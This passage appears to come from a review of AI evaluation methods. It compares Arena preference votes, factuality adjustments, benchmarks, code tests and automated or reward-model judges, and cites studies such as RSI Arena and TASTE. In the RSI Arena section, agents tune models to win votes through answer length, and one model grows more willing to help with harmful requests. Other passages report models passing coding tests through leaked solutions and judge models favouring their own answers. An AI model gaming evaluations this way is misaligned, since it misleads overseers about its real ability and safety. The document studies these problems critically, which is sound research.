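If 87% of claims are correct and mistakes are independent, an answer with five claims would be entirely correct only half the time (0.87^5 = 0.50). Mistakes probably cluster in certain answers, so the true share of fully correct answers is likely higher. Models were least factual on legal and government topics, so the tenant faces a higher risk of error.

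### How the ranking moved

Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the factuality weight increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models held steady or gained, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most openly available models also lost points.

People's ratings of new models have risen over time for almost every developer, but newer models were not always more factual. Among Google's models, the older Gemini 2.5 series remained the most reliable. OpenAI was the only developer whose main models had steadily improved in both ratings and factuality.

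Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality across models, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. Voters may still take facts into account. In the data from Fradkin and colleagues, differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Voters could therefore reject many of the worst answers without much effect on which model ranks first. For the same reason, a model's rank on either preference or factuality gives little assurance about any single answer.

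Arena's announcement does not report how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers, which would be a more direct measure. The closest estimate, based on figures from Fradkin and colleagues, is that an answer with an accuracy score of 3 beats an otherwise similar answer with a score of 7 in about 27% of decisive votes.

Arena presents the adjustment as an improvement on style control because it checks for errors directly instead of treating a polished style as a warning sign. This is an advantage, since a clear, well-organised answer keeps the credit for its presentation and loses points only if its claims are false.

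However, averaging treats all claims as equally important, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Adding obvious truths to an answer also makes a serious error count for less. With one false claim in five, the average is 80%, but with five more true claims it rises to 90%. Arena also acknowledges that its checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful.

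### Errors in the fact-checking

The announcement gives no error rate for the fact-checking agents. Arena describes their probabilities as calibrated, but calibrated probabilities can still fail to distinguish true claims from false ones. For example, if 87% of all claims are true, a system that gives every claim the same 87% probability is perfectly calibrated.

A small error rate in the checker could matter a lot because most claims are true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true and 100 are false, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims and catches 90% of the false ones. It would reject 45 true claims and 90 false ones, so a third of its rejections would be mistakes. It would also rate 86.5% of the claims as true, close to Arena's 87%, when 90% were.

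If such mistakes affected all models equally, they would mostly make the differences between models harder to see. They would distort the ranking if some models more often made claims that are hard to verify online, such as claims about specialist subjects or very recent events. To check for this distortion, Arena could have people review a random sample of the claims and publish each model's rates of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted claims.

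## Votes compared with benchmarks and code tests

Arena's fact-checking agents must judge for themselves whether a claim is true. Answer-key benchmarks and code tests don't need this judgment, because people decide in advance what counts as correct. If models that do well on such tests also win votes, voters are probably responding to more than presentation.

Vote scores and benchmark scores are hard to compare across commercial models because the models differ in size, training data and writing style all at once. On Compar:IA, the correlation between benchmark scores and unadjusted votes ranged from 0.38 to 0.75, depending on the benchmark. A cleaner comparison would start from one model and vary only how developers train it to answer.

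### Ten models from one base

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared human votes with test results. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could build better AI systems.) The researchers gave ten AI agents, each running on a different leading model, the same base model from NVIDIA. This base model could continue a text but had not learned to act as an assistant, or even to stop at the end of an answer. Each agent had six days and up to 1,000 hours of GPU time to turn the model into the best assistant it could. The agents chose the training data and wrote the code. They knew that human voters would judge the assistant and that it would be scored on tests, but they did not know which tests.

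The researchers then ran the ten finished models through 20 benchmarks, 16 on capability and 4 on safety. As a reference they used NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base, and measured how much of the distance to it each model had covered:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the base model scored 14.6 and NVIDIA Instruct scored 66.0. GPT-6 Astra's model scored 46.0, so its progress from the base model's score to NVIDIA Instruct's was 61%. A model's overall progress is its median progress on the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points.

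Over four days, visitors to a language-model conference and to a website voted on anonymous pairs of answers. They could write their own question or draw one from a bank of mostly real user requests. The researchers threw out votes from people who had not had time to read both answers, which left 1,291 of 1,685. The ratings use the 795 of these from conversations without web search.

The first three columns of numbers below describe this first stage. The last two show the changes in a second stage, when the agents trained on the votes. The ratings and their changes are adjusted for length and formatting.

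| Agent that trained the model | Vote rating | Benchmark progress | AIME 2026 score | Later change in votes | Later change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1095 | 76% | 20.0 | +6 | +11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1038 | 47% | 11.2 | +10 | −1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1025 | 42% | 0.0 | −14 | +4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1024 | 52% | 6.7 | +9 | −2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1002 | 57% | 6.7 | +68 | −18 |
| Kimi K3 | 982 | 35% | 0.0 | −13 | 0 |
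| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 41% | 10.4 | +45 | +3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 45% | 66.7 | +60 | +3 |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 32% | 0.0 | +98 | +1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 41% | 10.0 | +172 | +4 |

Overall progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the unadjusted vote ratings and 0.72 with the adjusted ones. Among individual benchmarks, SciCode, which tests scientific programming, reached 0.82 and GPQA Diamond 0.77. Correlations were much lower for two maths contests, at 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT. WildBench had the highest correlation, at 0.95, but it uses a language model to grade chat answers and has no answer key.

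Answer length predicted the votes about as well as the benchmarks did. The correlation between a model's median answer length and its unadjusted rating was 0.78. In individual comparisons, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

With only ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the interval around AIME's 0.10 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The study therefore gives good evidence that benchmarks and votes agree to some extent, but it can't show precisely how much, or that AIME is unrelated to votes. The ratings are also rough because they are based on only 795 votes. Most models' 95% intervals are 85 to 115 points wide,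 while only 57 points separate second place from seventh.

### Why the AIME leader came eighth

The model that Muse Spark trained answered two thirds of the AIME questions correctly, while NVIDIA Instruct answered 21.7% correctly without its reasoning mode. Voters ranked the same model eighth out of ten.

Muse Spark had trained the model on long worked solutions, so it wrote long reasoning before giving a short answer. Its correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 reasoning tokens, within the benchmark's limit of 32,768. The arena's limit was only 2,048 tokens per answer. In 8.6% of the model's answers, the reasoning used up this limit, and the arena had to cut it off and ask for a final answer. The arena also hid the reasoning from voters, so they often saw only a short or forced answer.

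Huang and colleagues conclude that the two evaluations measure different things, since benchmarks mostly test one skill in a fixed format, while people judge whole answers to their own questions. That is true, but the token limit also matters. A model that typically needs 6,000 tokens to solve a contest problem could not have shown voters that ability, and only 12% of the questions asked for mathematics.

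AIME was also a poor way to rank the other nine models. It has 30 questions, and none of the nine scored above 20%, so their order depends on a few answers. Much of the apparent conflict between voters and contest mathematics comes from one unusual model, Muse Spark's. Without it, the correlation with votes rises from 0.10 to 0.45 for AIME and from −0.30 to −0.15 for HMMT.

### Training on the votes

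In the second stage, each agent received its own model's comparisons (213 to 276 per model) and the votes on them, and had three more days to improve the model. The new models then competed in a second arena, where 1,096 votes counted towards the ratings. The old and new versions were never compared directly. The researchers measured each model's rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct, which was in both arenas unchanged.

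Eight of the ten models improved by this measure, and the median gain was 28 points. All ten comparisons use NVIDIA Instruct as the reference, which weakens this evidence. NVIDIA Instruct joined the first arena only on the third day, and the 95% interval for its rating in that arena runs from 990 to 1200. If that rating was 30 points too high by chance, every model would appear to gain 30 points later. The agents also had extra training time, so some of the improvement might have happened without the votes.

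The gains in votes were unrelated to the gains on benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.19. DeepSeek's model gained 172 points with voters but only 4 on benchmarks. MiniMax's gained 68 with voters and lost 18 on benchmarks, largely because its answers stopped following the format that the scoring programs needed. Without that model, the correlation is −0.07. An error in NVIDIA Instruct's rating can't explain this result because it would shift all ten rating changes equally.

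The agents responded to problems that voters had noticed, such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. Fixing these problems does little to raise scores on most benchmarks. The agents also responded to presentation, and one concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. DeepSeek's model gained the most, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. But Step's model gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length, and GPT-6 Astra's kept its place after cutting its median answer from 519 tokens to 305.

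The adjustment for style may not have fully removed the effect of length. The coefficient for length was 0.17 in the first arena and 0.39 in the second, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. With around a thousand votes, these estimates can easily vary by chance, and every adjusted rating depends on them.

Votes also did not reflect a decline in safety, which someone asking for travel advice would have no reason to notice. As the vote rating of MiniMax's model rose, its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, went from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100.

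### Code that works and code that people choose

Suppose a user asks for a function that uses a for loop to return the nth Fibonacci number. A model writes a function that calls itself instead. The function returns the right numbers and passes every test, but it doesn't use the loop the user asked for.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, use this example to argue that code tests leave out part of what programmers want. They wrote automatic checks for 30 instructions, such as keeping lines below a certain length or documenting code in a given format. They then added the instructions to problems from two existing benchmarks, one of practical programming tasks and one of contest problems, and combined two scores for each model:

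combined score = α × instructions followed + (1 − α) × problems solved

The combined score is a weighted average in which α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on following instructions and the rest goes to solving the problems. On the practical tasks, o4 mini solved 52% of the problems and followed 85% of the instructions, while Claude 4 Opus solved 51% and followed 89%. With α at 0.4, Claude moves ahead by 66 to 65.

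The researchers compared these scores for following instructions and solving problems with Arena's coding ratings, which drew on more than 800,000 votes. A mixture of the two scores matched the ratings better than either did alone. On the practical tasks, the best weight for following instructions was 40% when they compared the scores themselves and 70% when they compared only the order of the models. The instruction score alone predicted that order better than the problem-solving score did on practical tasks, by more than 0.1 in rank correlation, but the problem-solving score was the better predictor on contest problems.

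Some of the mixture's advantage is automatic. If researchers pick the weight after seeing the ratings, the best mixture can never do worse than either score alone, because they could always choose a weight of 0 or 1. A fairer test would choose the weight using some of the models and check it on the rest. Arena's voters also didn't give these 30 instructions, so the scores measure a general tendency of the models, not the quality of the answers people voted on. The pattern is still plausible, because someone writing software for work has to read and maintain the code, while a contest entry only has to produce the right output.

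Zhong and colleagues also cite Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two code suggestions. Its rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular code tests.

### Websites that a program explores

Tests are harder to write for a website, because a vague request such as "make me a Sudoku game" has many good results. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to explore each website as a software tester would, clicking buttons and trying unusual inputs. A program recorded which parts of the code had run. When three actions in a row ran no new code, another model looked at the unused code and suggested what to try.

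Language models then scored the site's appearance and usability from the recorded evidence, and checked the site against a list of requirements. These scores are judgements about a running program, so they are less objective than a pass or fail result but better suited to an open-ended request.

The researchers compared the scores with 197 votes from an internal copy of Arena's coding site. Six annotators had first reviewed every vote and corrected those that seemed careless. The site with the higher score won the vote in 168 pairs, or 85%. This is close to the 83% agreement between programmers and voters on BigCodeArena, although the programs and voters were different.

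Seventeen of the 29 disagreements came from the third of site pairs with the closest quality scores, where agreement was 74%. Only one came from the 50 pairs with the largest score differences. In that case, the voter preferred a polished Sudoku game to a plainer one, but the polished game crashed when someone tried to play it and the plainer one worked.

The annotators kept that vote when they reviewed it, so they may have considered it a legitimate preference. But correcting votes beforehand probably raised the agreement rate, because a careful reviewer tends to notice the same faults as an automated tester. The 85% figure measures how well the scores match human choices made after careful review, and agreement with ordinary arena votes might be lower.

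The study also found only a weak correlation, 0.36, between individual sites' scores for appearance and usability. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of 17 models for appearance and sixth for usability. A voter who looks only at the opening screen would get a reasonable idea of a site's appearance but not much idea of its usability. Even so, the study's ranking of the 17 models was similar to the ranking on Arena's own coding leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

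### Passing code that reviewers reject

Software projects test code more strictly than arena votes do. A maintainer usually decides whether to accept a change into the project, and the maintainers are responsible for the code afterward.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and tests check its fix. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how inconsistent their own decisions were.

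The allowance is necessary because maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions. The four also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. If they approved 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or failed to solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. However, the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a fix after a review. The result shows that a benchmark score overstates how much code is ready to use, but a model might satisfy the maintainers if it could revise its work.

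Acceptance in real projects has its own biases. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared changes by AI agents and by people in projects with the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's. Almost all approved changes were then accepted into the project (95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's). But human authors could often accept their own work. In the Airbyte project, they did so for 136 of 145 changes that nobody else had approved. When only changes accepted by someone else were counted, agents and people did about equally well.

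A project's acceptance rate depends partly on who has permission to accept changes. It also doesn't show how many of the rejected changes had passed their tests, so it can't be compared directly with the maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench Verified.

### When the test is at fault

A model can also get a low benchmark score because the scoring program can't read its answers. GPQA Diamond requires each answer to end with a line such as "Answer: C". In *RSI Arena*, the model that Step trained left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%. Of the 80 answers the program could read, about 36 (45%) were correct.

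MiniMax's model shows the same problem even more clearly. Its score fell from 48.3% in the first stage to 4.7% in the second, as the number of answers without the line rose from 80 to 1,435. Among the readable answers, it was right about 51% of the time before and 50% after. Its knowledge of science had probably not changed, and a voter reading the answers would have had no trouble finding the chosen option. (A program that needs to read the model's output would have trouble, so the format error is a real fault, just not the one that the benchmark is meant to measure.)

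Code tests can reject good work for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it had chosen a different name. In another, the description covered only one of the three bugs the tests checked for.

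The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is closer to that estimate than it looks, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had struggled with. The flawed tasks it found number about 82, or 16% of the full set of 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

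Models may have passed some of the faulty tasks because they had seen the solutions. The benchmark uses public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the description didn't, and correctly placed it in a later release of the software. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce another task's description and fix from its ID alone.

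OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are also broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The best score is 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests help explain this, and leaked answers may have contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

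### The methods side by side

| | Preference votes | Answer-key benchmarks | Code tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Volunteers vote for free, but every new model needs new votes | Expensive to write and check, cheap to reuse | Also expensive to build, and need a working copy of the software | To build SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks |
| Speed | Depends on how many people visit | Can start as soon as a model is ready | Can start as soon as a model is ready | Huang and colleagues took four days to collect 1,291 usable votes |
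| Repeatability | Voters and requests change | The questions and answers stay the same | The tests stay the same, but software versions can affect results | NVIDIA Instruct came within 2.7 points of its published scores on six benchmarks, but its first vote rating had an interval 210 points wide |
| Leaked questions | Low risk when users write new requests | High risk once the questions are public | High risk, since the original fixes are often public too | The first AIME 2026 problem had appeared word for word in a 2024 data set |
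| Saturation | No highest possible score, because ratings are relative | Little room for improvement near 100% | Faulty tests can lower the limit | The best SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Coverage | Whatever visitors ask about | Questions with a fixed answer | Programs whose behaviour someone can specify | About 12% of the questions in *RSI Arena* asked for advice, which rarely has one right answer |
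| What it misses | Faults that the voter doesn't notice | Whether the answer suits the person who asked | Whether the code is easy to read and maintain | A voter chose the Sudoku game that crashed |

Most of the work on a benchmark comes before any model is tested, so a developer can test a hundred versions of a model for little more than the price of running them. An arena has to collect new votes for each version, and a close comparison can need thousands. Benchmarks are therefore more practical during development, even for a developer who ultimately cares about user preferences.

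A repeatable score can still be misleading. A scoring program that requires an "Answer:" line will reject correct answers without one every time it runs. Votes vary more from one round to the next, but most readers would recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format.

One advantage of test errors over voting errors is that people can trace them. Engineers can rerun a rejected program, find the check that failed and decide whether it was reasonable, as they did with get_annotation. If it wasn't, repairing it corrects the result for every model. Nobody can trace the vote for the broken Sudoku game this way, because votes come without reasons. But people only find test errors if they examine the tests, and SWE-bench Verified had been in use for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit.

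## Votes compared with automated judges

Unlike a benchmark or a code test, an automated judge can compare two drafts of the tenant's letter without a gold answer, so it can cover the same requests as an arena. But the judge itself is hard to check. Developers usually measure its accuracy by how often it picks the same winners as human voters, so a judge can do well by sharing the voters' mistakes. For example, voters on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations, so a judge that ignored those citations would probably agree with the votes less often than one that rewarded them.

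### Two ways to judge the same pair

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with instructions. A program sends it the tenant's request, both letters and some criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness. The model writes a short assessment and then names a winner or gives the probability that one letter is better.

The order in which an automated judge sees two answers can change its verdict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well models judge research proposals, found that swapping two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. If the judge gives one answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

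A reward model works differently. It reads one answer at a time, together with the request, and produces a single number. During training, a program adjusts the model so that answers people voted for get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. The difference between two numbers then gives a prediction:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score for each answer instead of each language model. If the firm letter scores 1.2 and the friendly one 0.6, the reward model predicts that 65% of voters would choose the firm letter.

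A developer can tell a prompted judge to ignore length or check a legal deadline, whereas a reward model applies only the preferences it learned from past votes. Neither can account for facts the user didn't mention, such as a tenant's upcoming lease renewal.

Arena reports that its text reward model, trained on millions of votes, predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It says prompted judges struggle to choose because many requests on the site are hard and both competing answers are strong. The reward model has learned which answers voters tend to prefer in such cases, which makes it better at predicting votes but not necessarily at recognising the better answer.

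### What an agreement rate means

The simplest measure of an automated judge is how often it picks the same winner as a voter. A rate of only 64% can be the highest possible. If voters prefer model A's answer to model B's with a probability of 64% in every comparison, a judge does best by always picking A, and it will still disagree with 36% of the votes.

Two voters would agree with each other even less often in this example. Both would choose A in 41% of cases and both would choose B in 13%, so they would agree in 54%. Agreement between voters is therefore an essential baseline, because it shows how much of a judge's error comes from the votes themselves. A judge that scores above this baseline may only be more consistent than people, without having better judgement.

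The number of options also affects kappa. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five language models as judges, and the best setup reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.55. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%, roughly as expected if the judge could also declare a tie. With only two equally common options, 71.0% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42.

An automated judge can match voters' ranking of models more easily than their single votes, because random errors average out over many comparisons. This may help explain why WildBench, which relies on a prompted judge, followed the votes so closely in *RSI Arena*. Consistent errors do not average out, so if a judge favors one model's habits more than voters do, extra comparisons will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

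### Judges that favour their own answers

Many prompted judges also compete in the rankings. In September 2026, Arena reported that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a judge that chose them 70% more often would do so in 68%, a difference of about 200 rating points. The increase can't be the same for every model, because a 70% increase on a 60% win rate would exceed 100%.

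Comparing a judge model's choices with human votes is a better test of whether it favors its own answers than counting how often it picks them, because a strong model should win often. But voters miss errors, and if they choose a confident wrong answer where the judge rightly prefers its own, the comparison will count this as bias.

Questions with checkable answers help to show whether a model judge favours its own answers out of bias or because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that self-preference was mostly justified on such questions, since the models that favoured their own answers tended to be right. Self-preference was harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong. A model that makes a false claim when answering is likely to approve the same claim when judging.

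A judge model may vote for its own wrong answer out of ignorance rather than favouritism, and approve the same mistake in any other model's answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used 37,448 queries to compare how often a judge voted for its own wrong answers with how often it voted for other models' wrong answers. Only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this correction.

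In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies sometimes assumed that people and language models use a rating scale in the same way. When answers are scored out of ten, a lenient judge that adds a point to every score will rate its own answers above the human average without favouring them over anyone else's.

The evidence suggests that some judges do favor their own outputs, but the effect is smaller and less general than the raw numbers imply. Whatever the size of the effect, it is safer not to use a model being compared as the only judge. A judge from the same company as one of the models may not be neutral either. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's guidance on auditing judges warns that they may give higher scores to related models.

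### Length and lists

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford University, is the best-known attempt to correct a judge's bias toward longer answers. A prompted judge compares a model's answers to about 800 requests with those of a fixed opponent, and the model's score is its win rate. The early version was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for more detail.

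In 2024 the researchers introduced a length-controlled version. It fits a formula that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difficulty of the request and the difference in length between the two answers. It then calculates what the win rate would be if the answers were the same length. Under this version, the same concise answers scored 41.9% and the detailed ones 51.6%. A few months later, LMSYS applied much the same idea to human votes and called it style control.

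Controlling for answer length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The arena ratings in that comparison still reflected voters' preference for longer answers. The correction probably brought the two rankings closer because AlpacaEval's automated judge had been rewarding length even more than voters did.

Later results suggest that only some automated judges prefer longer answers. Soumik measured this preference on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favoured expanded answers, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44, while GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version (−0.12). Applying the same length correction to all AI judges would therefore make some of them worse.

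The same study also compared complete answers with truncated ones. All five judges preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of cases. Even Claude, which preferred answers without padding, chose the longer answer when the extra text was needed. Judges evidently respond to the content of added text as well as its length. Truncated answers are an easy test, however, because they may stop in the middle of a point.

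Formatting had a larger effect than length for some judges. Soumik's measure of style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring formatted text over plain prose. The order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04, much smaller than the swings in *TASTE*, perhaps because order matters more when the judge finds the choice difficult.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. In a separate test, changes in length reversed 36.6% of its verdicts. Some of these reversals might have happened without any rewriting, since judges don't always repeat their choices. Turning an answer into a list can also make it clearer.

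The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj's team showed that people, like automated judges, prefer lists. But the people in that experiment disliked padding, whereas Llama and Gemini favoured expanded answers in Soumik's tests. Automated judges can therefore pick up some preferences that most voters share and others that they don't.

Changing a judge's instructions and procedure can reduce these biases. The most effective combination of corrections in Soumik's study raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Flash reached 71.0%, slightly above Sonnet's 69.5%, at about a fifteenth of the price. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o improved too little to rule out chance.

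### Ratings before the votes arrive

A new model on Arena has no votes, and collecting enough takes days. Since 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site has used AutoEval to give new models a provisional rating from its reward model in the meantime. The rating takes less than an hour to calculate.

A program samples real requests from the live site, each with an answer that another model gave. The new model answers the same requests. The reward model then scores both answers to each request, and the formula above turns the difference into a fractional vote. If the new model's answer has a 65% chance of winning, the new model receives 0.65 of a win. The program combines these fractional votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates ratings in the usual way, which puts the new model on the same scale as the others.

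For this to work, the probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a 65% chance of winning win about 65% of the time. If the reward model's probabilities were too extreme, strong new models would be rated too high and weak ones too low. Arena therefore includes ties in the training, and it notes that a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones. It also has to keep retraining the reward model, because users' expectations change and new models make fewer obvious mistakes. The site labels the provisional scores and updates them once enough people have voted.

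Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released later. The AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most scores fell well inside the live confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the live ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

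This result is impressive because a direct contest between two models 10 points apart would need almost 13,000 decisive votes. The accuracy on small gaps is better evidence than the correlation, since almost any sensible method can order models that differ by hundreds of points. However, the test covered at most three months of new models before the launch, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a reward model loses accuracy as it ages.

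The test also can't detect faults that the reward model shares with voters. If people overlook a model's confident errors, a reward model trained on their choices may overlook them too, and the close match with later votes will look like a success. AutoEval quickly forecasts an arena rating but doesn't independently check whether the rating is deserved.

### Judges that use the program

An automated judge with the right tools can see more than a voter. *WebCraftBench* used an agent to explore websites before scoring them, and Arena's *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied a similar approach. In the Arena study, the AI agent GPT-5.6 Luna operates each web application much as a visitor would. A judge then compares two applications using the record of the agent's interactions, usually along with the applications' code.

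The study compared this judge with one that saw only the code and one that also saw a screenshot. Interaction improved agreement with people's votes for both a prompted judge and a reward model. A judge that saw the record of an agent's visit but no code agreed with 69.0% of votes, almost the same as a reward model trained on the full code (69.7%). The code and the running application seem to contain much of the same information about which version people will like.

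An agent that chose each action in light of the last one got the best results. Agents that planned everything at once or followed simple rules did worse, and the gap grew when the judge had no code to read. For example, an agent with a fixed plan may never reach the puzzle in a Sudoku game that opens with a menu.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a comparable judge built by the Chinese developer Qwen. A planner chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form, and a language model scores the results against a checklist. The checklist makes the judge rely less on general taste, though someone still has to decide what belongs on it.

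The agreement of about 69% in Arena's study is well below the 85% on *WebCraftBench*, but that study used different applications and had annotators correct careless votes first. Without a second set of people judging the applications in Arena's study, it is hard to know how much of the 31% disagreement comes from errors by the judge.

The interactive judge also helped produce better applications. Arena says in its November 2026 summary that the judge improved the results of spending extra computation on each request from 55.4% to 75.5%. Training a model with a judge that relied only on interaction raised the model's rating by 50 points, enough to win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal rival.

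### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal is harder to judge than a website. An agent can observe what a website does, but nobody knows yet whether a proposed experiment will work or whether its result will matter. Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* to test whether language models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers judging those for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and reported their confidence. The table shows how often a researcher's preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

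| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

At first the experts agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion didn't help overall, but the experts who were still strongly confident afterwards agreed more often with the other pair. They can't have persuaded that pair, because the two pairs had separate discussions.

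For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only choices by strongly confident researchers whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

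Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about four of the other 18. The models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told judges not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models, but the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

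The experts' choices are an uncertain standard. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% from someone misreading the text. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. This matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. The reader also thought that the models, which had no web search, had too little to work with.

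An alternative is to score the research by its results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems, had the same coding agent run the experiments they designed, and measured how much computation each researcher needed to reach a given result. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5, although the uncertainty was large (95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

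Designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem is worth studying, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the *TASTE* results. Still, a model that predicts experts' preferences poorly may be good at the work those preferences are supposed to guide. Researchers can find this out by running the experiments, but not by collecting more expert votes.

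## Votes on long pieces of work

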